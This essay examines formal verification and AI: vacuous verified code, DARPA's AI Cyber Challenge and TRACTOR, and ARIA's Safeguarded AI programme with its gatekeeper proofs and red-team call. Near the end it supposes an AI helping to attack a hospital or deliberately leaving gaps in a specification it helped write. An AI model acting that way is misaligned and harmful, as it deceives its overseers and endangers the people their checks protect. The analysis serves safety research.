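In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) show how a score can mislead. They reproduced an earlier method for generating verified code, using Claude Opus 4.7. On one standard set of problems, the verifier accepted 99.1 per cent of the programs, but only 1.9 per cent of the accepted programs came with a proof tied to the separate specification. In 94.7 per cent, the code contained no statement of what the result should be. The verifier made no mistake, because there was hardly anything for it to prove. Even when the code includes such a statement, it can be too weak to help. For example,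 a program meant to alphabetize a list can pass by returning an empty one.

Vempaty and colleagues caution that a useful condition can appear outside the specification file, so the 1.9 per cent figure does not measure how many proofs are worthwhile. Their own system ties every proof to a specification, yet between 11 and 15 per cent of its verified Rust programs still failed hidden tests. Fisher's benchmark would also have to grade the specifications, because a company that trained its models only to raise the acceptance rate could otherwise rank first without making anyone safer.

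### Someone has to decide what to prove

The hardest objection to her argument is the difficulty of getting the specification right. Cook himself called that "by far the hardest part" of the work. His example was a common compliance rule that all data at rest is encrypted.

The rule is harder to write in logic than it sounds. The specification has to list which encryption methods count if it is to exclude, for example, a toy cipher from a cereal box. It also has to define whether "at rest" covers data that circulates around a network indefinitely without ever reaching a disk. Cook's answer was to name particular storage systems and encryption functions, and by then he had revised the rule three or four times.

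Mathematicians face a milder form of the problem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks correct but is false, because in Lean the natural numbers include zero. It also reports that of 290 OpenAI results published with Lean code, around 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said the code did so, but a reader who knew only that it had passed the checker could easily have assumed it.

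Cook replies that AI can help people examine a specification. An Amazon product translates a written policy, such as a company's rules on family leave, into logic. It works out unusual cases and shows the policy's owner the result the rules would give in each. If the owner dislikes a result, the software revises the translation. When an employee later asks a question, the product translates the question several times and uses a theorem prover to test whether the versions agree. Because these translations can still be wrong, Amazon advertises up to 99 per cent accuracy instead of certainty. Cook expects rules about software to be easier to translate than employment law.

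This should catch many mistakes, since people often find it easier to recognise a wrong answer than to write a correct rule. It helps less with a requirement nobody thought of. Cook acknowledged this when he imagined a perfect tool that could answer any question about a program. Someone might ask it 5,000 questions and like every answer, and the next question could still reveal a serious problem.

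### What Fisher's office did about it

Fisher oversaw several attempts to put these ideas into practice at I2O, while programme managers ran them day to day. The best known is the AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA announced in August 2023 with $29.5 million in prizes, according to Darktrace's *'A world where software vulnerabilities are the exception'*. Teams had to build systems that find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft gave the teams access to their tools. The organisers planted flaws in real programs so that they could score every team on the same material.

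Forty-two teams competed in the semifinal in August 2024. Their systems worked on five projects, including the Linux kernel. They found 22 planted flaws, patched 15 of them, and found one real flaw that nobody had known about. Seven teams received $2 million each and went on to the final in August 2025, around the time Fisher left DARPA. DARPA reported that the systems in the final found 54 planted flaws, patched 43 of them, and found 18 real flaws. Team Atlanta won the first prize of $4 million.

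Fisher later cited the contest as evidence that AI can find and fix bugs "at speed and scale." The contest supports that claim, but not the part of her argument about proof. Finding 54 flaws does not show that no others remain, and outside a contest nobody knows how many there are to find. Fisher had described the aim modestly on The Gradient podcast in December 2023. The Cipher Brief quotes her as hoping that AI could quickly fix "a lot of the low-hanging fruit".

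TRACTOR, short for Translating All C to Rust, is closer to her argument because it aims to eliminate memory errors as a class. The programme combines machine learning with conventional program analysis to translate old C code automatically. A crude translation would leave much of the code in blocks where Rust's checks are switched off, so TRACTOR aims to produce the code an experienced Rust programmer would write.

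Translation also makes the specification problem easier, because the old program can serve as the specification for the new one. Cook called proving two programs equivalent "one of the easiest things to do in formal methods". But the two programs cannot match exactly where the C code has a memory error, because the translation is meant to remove such errors. Everywhere else, a faithful translation preserves the original's mistakes, so if the C program let the wrong person log in, the Rust version will too.

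I2O also looked at the risks of AI itself. Fisher said on The Gradient that she worried about people trusting chatbots too much, and about "agents run amok", persuasive AI agents that can write code and run it over the internet. Her office planned a small research effort called FACT, which would prompt people to question what a chatbot tells them before acting on it. Fisher told The Cognitive Revolution that formal methods would help to confine "a super aggressive AI". Software proved to confine an AI limits what the AI can reach, but doesn't make its advice honest or its aims good.

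### Motivation, markets and incentives

When the podcast's host asked how long it would take to rewrite the world's insecure software, Fisher called this "a question of motivation more than a question for technology". She cited the year-2000 date bug as a precedent. Many older programs stored years as two digits and would have misread 2000, so governments and companies mobilised to repair them in time.

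The comparison shows that a huge repair is possible, but the date bug had a fixed deadline, and every organisation knew roughly what would happen if it did nothing. Insecure software has no deadline, a difference Fisher acknowledged when she compared society, after some 20 years of worsening attacks, to a frog in slowly heating water. Breaking Defense's *DARPA aims to make defense firms ‘much, much harder’ to hack* reported her argument in June 2025 that an enemy planning a serious attack would not give warning by trying it early, so she does not find a quiet past reassuring.

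Cook relies more on the market. He pays extra for phones and computers with a good reputation for security, and sees Amazon teams adopting formal methods as AI makes them cheaper. New products partly support his view. The start-up Harmonic has extended its AI prover, Aristotle, to C software and hardware designs, according to EconoTimes' *Harmonic Adds Formal Checks for C Software and Verilog Hardware* (2026).

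But one of Cook's stories undermines his optimism. A company he worked for isolated its device drivers, the programs that control hardware, from the core of the operating system. This slowed some games, so the company moved the drivers into the core and lost the protection. Customers notice a slow game at once, but a missing safeguard may never affect them, or may mainly harm someone else. Fisher's call for incentives is stronger on this point. She wants society to reward good code, discourage bad code and replace what is already running in critical infrastructure.

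She did not say in the interview who should pay or what the penalties should be. At I2O she had a reason to avoid such questions, since in her words "DARPA doesn't do policy". Bradley and Sastry are more specific in *The Great Refactor*, which proposes that the US government spend $100 million on using AI to help move 100 million lines of open-source code to Rust before 2030. The Atlantic Council's *Cybersecurity Strategy for the United States Part 2* (2026) recommends a task force of officials and companies to spread formal methods, with memory-safe languages as a first step where money is short.

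In her keynote, Fisher suggested a more commercial tactic, promoting verified code for its speed. It often runs faster than the code it replaces, and she had learned that managers are easier to persuade with performance than with security.

Resilient Software Systems was her most direct attempt to create demand. DARPA held round tables with defence contractors and planned to encourage bidders to include resilient software in their proposals. It also announced seed funding for companies that make the tools, and planned a trial on one working system from each military service. The Air Force went first and chose the MQ-9 partly because the technical and cultural barriers were low. Success there would give the other services an example to copy but would be weak evidence that the approach can overcome resistance elsewhere.

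## Safeguarded AI: from checking an AI's actions to verifying what it makes

David "davidad" Dalrymple, who designed Safeguarded AI for ARIA, originally wanted mathematical guarantees about what an AI system would do while running something in the physical world, such as a power grid. That is a harder problem than proving software correct. Before Fisher arrived, ARIA shifted the programme's focus to having AI produce verified software, which is much closer to her own work.

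### The gatekeeper plan

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) starts from the weakness of ordinary safety tests. Developers put a finite set of questions to a model and count the unsafe answers, or they ask skilled people to provoke the worst answers they can. These tests can reveal a problem, but a clean result gives little confidence because users will try prompts that nobody tested. Dalrymple wanted to show that the probability of an unsafe outcome stays below a stated limit in every situation within a defined and possibly infinite range.

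This required a world model, a mathematical description of the part of the world the AI would act on. A safety specification would define harm in terms of that model and limit the probability of harm. AI would help experts write the model and the specification, and people would review every change. AI would also search for a proof certificate, evidence that lets a simple program confirm that the limit holds.

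The gatekeeper would let an AI system operate only if the proof checker accepted its certificate. In the full workflow, this check would take place before deployment and cover the AI's behaviour in every modelled situation, so nobody would have to approve its actions one at a time. Proving anything about large neural networks is hard, so Dalrymple also planned to retrain powerful models into networks that were easier to verify.

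*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) placed the idea in a wider family of approaches, which it called guaranteed safe AI. Its 17 authors included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Nora Ammann, who now runs the programme.

Dalrymple also had a political aim. If the method worked, companies and governments might agree to use the most powerful AI only inside such safeguards. He thought they would have reason to keep to this agreement if the safeguards could make superhuman AI safe to release within 15 years and, in the meantime, deliver more than 5 per cent of the economic value of unconstrained AI.

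### A power grid as an example

Balancing an electricity grid was one of Dalrymple's own examples. Suppose an operator will hand the job to an AI only if the chance that the AI causes a blackout in a given year is below 1 in 10,000. Dalrymple's sample specification uses the same limit. It compares two runs of the model with the same weather, equipment faults and demand. The AI is in control in one run and does nothing in the other, which for a grid presumably means that the existing system carries on. The requirement is then:

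P(blackout with the AI, and no blackout without it) < 0.0001

This is stricter than requiring the AI to do better overall. In an invented example of a million simulated years, the existing system has blackouts in 10,000 of them and the AI in only 2,000. The AI prevents blackouts in 8,500 years but causes them in 500 years when the existing system would have coped. Its rate of new blackouts is 5 in 10,000, so it fails. A regulator might reasonably prefer the AI anyway, and mathematics cannot settle that choice.

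A certificate can prove that the limit holds, which simulation cannot do because it samples only some of the possibilities. One kind that Dalrymple lists, a supermartingale, gives a risk score to every state the grid could be in. The score is never negative, and it is at least 1 in any blackout. With the AI in control, the expected score after the next step is never higher than the current score. If the grid starts with a score of 0.0001, the chance that it ever reaches a blackout is at most 0.0001, because a larger chance would push the expected score above its starting value. This simple version limits the chance of any blackout, including those that no controller could prevent, so a real grid would need a certificate that compares the two runs.

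Every part of this can fail. If the world model treats power station breakdowns as independent, but a heatwave stops several stations at once, the proof remains valid and blackouts still happen. The specification might cover blackouts but not wear on transformers, so an AI could prevent blackouts during the year in question by wearing out transformers that then fail afterwards. A bug in the proof checker could let through a false certificate.

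The search for a proof may also find nothing, even when the controller is safe. This is the least dangerous failure because the old system keeps running, but if it happens often, the safeguard is useless. Finally, the operator must run exactly the network that the proof describes. Dalrymple listed software that could ensure this only as a "stretch goal".

### Can anyone model the world well enough?

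Ammann defended the approach in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. The critiques she considered most substantive were Zac Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* and Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*.

Dickson objects that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules for proving what will happen. Even with such rules, a prover would need accurate data on the starting conditions, which are very hard to collect. Hatfield-Dodds said one proposal amounted to asking for about a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

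Dickson had written that most advocates expect proofs that effectively guarantee a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe replied that this misdescribed the goal, because a specification can allow for a small probability of harm. That is true, and the grid example does so, but it doesn't answer the complaint about models. The 1 in 10,000 probability is calculated inside the model and leaves out the chance that the model is wrong.

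A better reply is that a cautious model need not be accurate. Modellers can let demand take any value between two extremes instead of relying on a forecast. A proof that covers the whole range also covers the real grid, as long as the grid stays within that range. Dalrymple's plan allowed for this by including uncertainties to which nobody can assign a probability. But a wide enough range may include situations in which no controller could prevent a blackout, so no controller could be proved safe. A commenter on Ammann's reply called it "risible" to claim that such models could be both sound and useful.

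The same commenter thought monitoring an AI in operation was an excellent idea, but pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. This objection is weaker, because the guarantee depends on the model matching the grid. It makes sense to watch for signs of a mismatch and hand control to a simpler backup if any appear. But the warning may come too late when one failure quickly causes another.

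Some harms are difficult to define. Another comment on the same post asked how anyone would write a specification that forbids an AI to exploit human psychology, or build a cautious model of psychology to prove it against. The commenter also asked how much economically valuable work would be left if AI were used only for tasks that people can specify. Dalrymple's international agreement depended on the answer being more than 5 per cent, a figure he gave as a condition for success, not as an estimate of what safeguarded AI would achieve.

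Critics were more positive about verified software. One said AI could help secure computer systems even if most of the plan was unrealistic. Hatfield-Dodds was "broadly a fan" of using AI to build verified tools, but said this was no substitute for work on AI safety. ARIA has since moved towards verified software, so his warning now applies to more of the programme.

### The change of course in November 2025

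ARIA announced the change on 28 November 2025 in an interview with Dalrymple, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*. It had cancelled the programme's machine-learning area, which would have given £18 million to a non-profit organisation to develop the AI for the gatekeeper. An earlier phase funded up to five teams for three and a half months to prepare full proposals, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page.

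Dalrymple said that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that general-purpose models would soon have many of the abilities that ARIA had planned to pay for. He also thought that he would probably have chosen none of the applicants. He had not realised that ARIA could abandon the competition so close to its deadline until its chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Ilan Gur, then chief executive, agreed.

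Fisher does not appear in Dalrymple's account of the decision. ARIA named her Gur's successor only nine days before publishing the interview, which refers to her as "our incoming CEO". She was still at RAND when she spoke to The Cognitive Revolution in December.

Ammann gave another reason in May 2026, writing in her revised plan, *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme would therefore try to make society more resilient, which does not depend on that agreement. ARIA moved the £18 million into tools for modelling and proof.

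Faster progress in AI justifies only part of the change. General models have become very good at finding proofs, so a specialist prover would probably have been a poor use of the money. But the gatekeeper plan also needed networks that are easy to verify, and it is less clear that AI companies will train them without being paid to. More capable AI also makes guarantees about its behaviour more urgent. The fading prospect of an agreement explains the new direction better, since a gatekeeper protects people only from AI whose developers choose to use one. ARIA also gave up much of the work that could have tested whether the critics were right.

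### The programme under Nora Ammann

Since Ammann took over, ARIA has listed Dalrymple as a technical adviser. Before joining ARIA, Ammann co-founded and led PIBBSS, a research initiative on AI risk and governance.

Her plan starts from a practical problem: AI agents can write software much faster than anyone can check it. She wants the same agents to produce proofs along with the software. Most of the programme builds the tools for this, in four areas:

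- **Theory.** Researchers are designing a common mathematical language for describing very different systems, including software, machines and the neural networks that control them. Ammann compares the ambition to Edgar Codd's relational model of 1970, the basis of most modern databases.
- **Infrastructure.** Existing proof tools were made for people. Ammann wants a shared database in which many AI agents can work in parallel. It would accept a theorem only with a proof, so anyone could rely on its contents as long as the checker and the starting axioms were sound.
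- **Human-AI interaction.** When AI writes the proofs, people need to concentrate on the specifications and assumptions. The tools should show reviewers odd cases and hidden assumptions, so that a small group can supervise many agents.
- **Social integration.** Somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable and who should have a say. A regulator also needs to know that a proof describes the product a company is selling and not some other version of it.

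ARIA's *Funded projects* listed 22 theory projects in June 2026, and by September ARIA had marked at least seven as closed. Those still active included Mirco Giacobbe's work on supermartingales at the University of Birmingham and Alessandro Abate's on certifying AI agents at Oxford. So ARIA still funds research on guarantees about how AI behaves. Ammann's plan also keeps the idea of limiting the harm an AI does compared with an AI that does nothing.

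ARIA also funds Metron, a project close to the benchmark Fisher has asked for. Galois, which created the Ivory language for HACMS, is developing it with two partners to test how well AI can reason formally about code and where it fails.

The remaining part of the programme applies these methods to real systems. It starts with cybersecurity, where Ammann cites HACMS as evidence that the approach can work. Energy, transport, medical devices and scientific models may follow. For scientific models, the aim may have to shift from correctness to consistency, because nobody can prove that a climate model represents the climate accurately.

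The programme ends in late 2027, which leaves little time for work on power grids. As of May 2026, ARIA had allocated all the money for tools but not all the money for applications, and Ammann had not decided whether to hold another funding round in 2027.

### What the proofs now guarantee

In the original plan, the theorem was that an AI system's actions would keep the probability of harm below the limit in every situation the model allows. The theorem in the cybersecurity work is instead about something an AI has made. It might establish that a server never admits a user without valid credentials.

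Neither theorem shows that an AI has good aims. The gatekeeper would at least have limited the damage that a badly motivated AI could do in the area it controlled. A proof about a server does not limit the AI that wrote it, which could write a flawless server for one customer and help another attack a hospital.

The AI's aims can also affect the software. A checker stops an AI from passing off a false proof, but the AI could still hide unwanted behaviour that the specification doesn't rule out. An AI that helps to write the specification could deliberately leave such a gap. Ammann's plan assumes that AI can speed up the work without anyone trusting it blindly, but she writes that the size of the benefit still depends on how "aligned and reliable" the models are. She leaves open whether they will remain steerable through 2030.

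### The £20 million cybersecurity call

ARIA opened its main test of the new approach on 20 May 2026, about three months after Fisher took office. Its call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), offers £20 million for three to six "blue teams", which build and verify software, and one red team, which attacks it. Each blue team gets about £2.5–3.5 million and the red team £2–3 million. ARIA expects a typical blue team to have two to four people and spend up to £200,000 on computing in an average cycle.

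Each cycle lasts eight weeks. The blue team spends six weeks building a component and proving its security properties. The red team, which can watch the work throughout, then has one week to break in. In the final week the blue team studies the results and agrees a new target with ARIA. The teams may keep ownership of their software but must publish their specifications and proofs. ARIA wants the attacks because a proof cannot show that its specification is complete or that its assumptions are true.

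One suggested target is an SSH server, the program through which administrators log in to distant machines. A single bug in one can give an attacker control of millions of computers. A blue team would have to verify at least the login procedure and the code that reads incoming messages, assuming an attacker can send any data. ARIA is also interested in proof checkers and in the systems that run AI models, where a break-in could expose private data or let someone steal the model.

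The HACMS red team spent six weeks attacking a single quadcopter, while ARIA's will have one week per cycle to attack three to five systems at once. Having access during construction and using AI should help ARIA's team, but a component that survives such a hurried attack has not passed a very demanding test.

ARIA argues that proof could give defenders a lasting advantage, since an attacker has nothing to exploit if software cannot depart from its specified behaviour. ARIA limits this claim to attacks on code, excluding those that rely on tricked employees, badly configured systems or compromised suppliers. It estimates that purely technical attacks account for 30–40 per cent of the cost of cyberattacks, so even complete success would leave most of that cost in place.

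Saxe (2026), in *Even superintelligent AI can’t just fix all the security bugs*, doubts that complete success is possible. Modern programs belong to systems spread across organisations that do not share their code, so nobody can verify the whole without dangerous simplifications. This is a milder form of the objection to world models. A proof about a server also depends on assumptions about its surroundings, but engineers can keep those assumptions few, as in the SSH example, which assumes nothing about incoming messages.

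ARIA planned to start the first projects on 1 September 2026. In early December it was still promising on its programme page to announce the successful teams "in the coming months", so it is too early to judge their work. Only blue teams can still apply, which suggests that ARIA has found its red team.

AI has meanwhile kept improving faster than the programme can fund projects. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), its model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The number of proofs the blue teams produce will therefore be a poor measure of what ARIA's money has added. It will matter more whether their specifications survive the red team and whether anyone uses the software.
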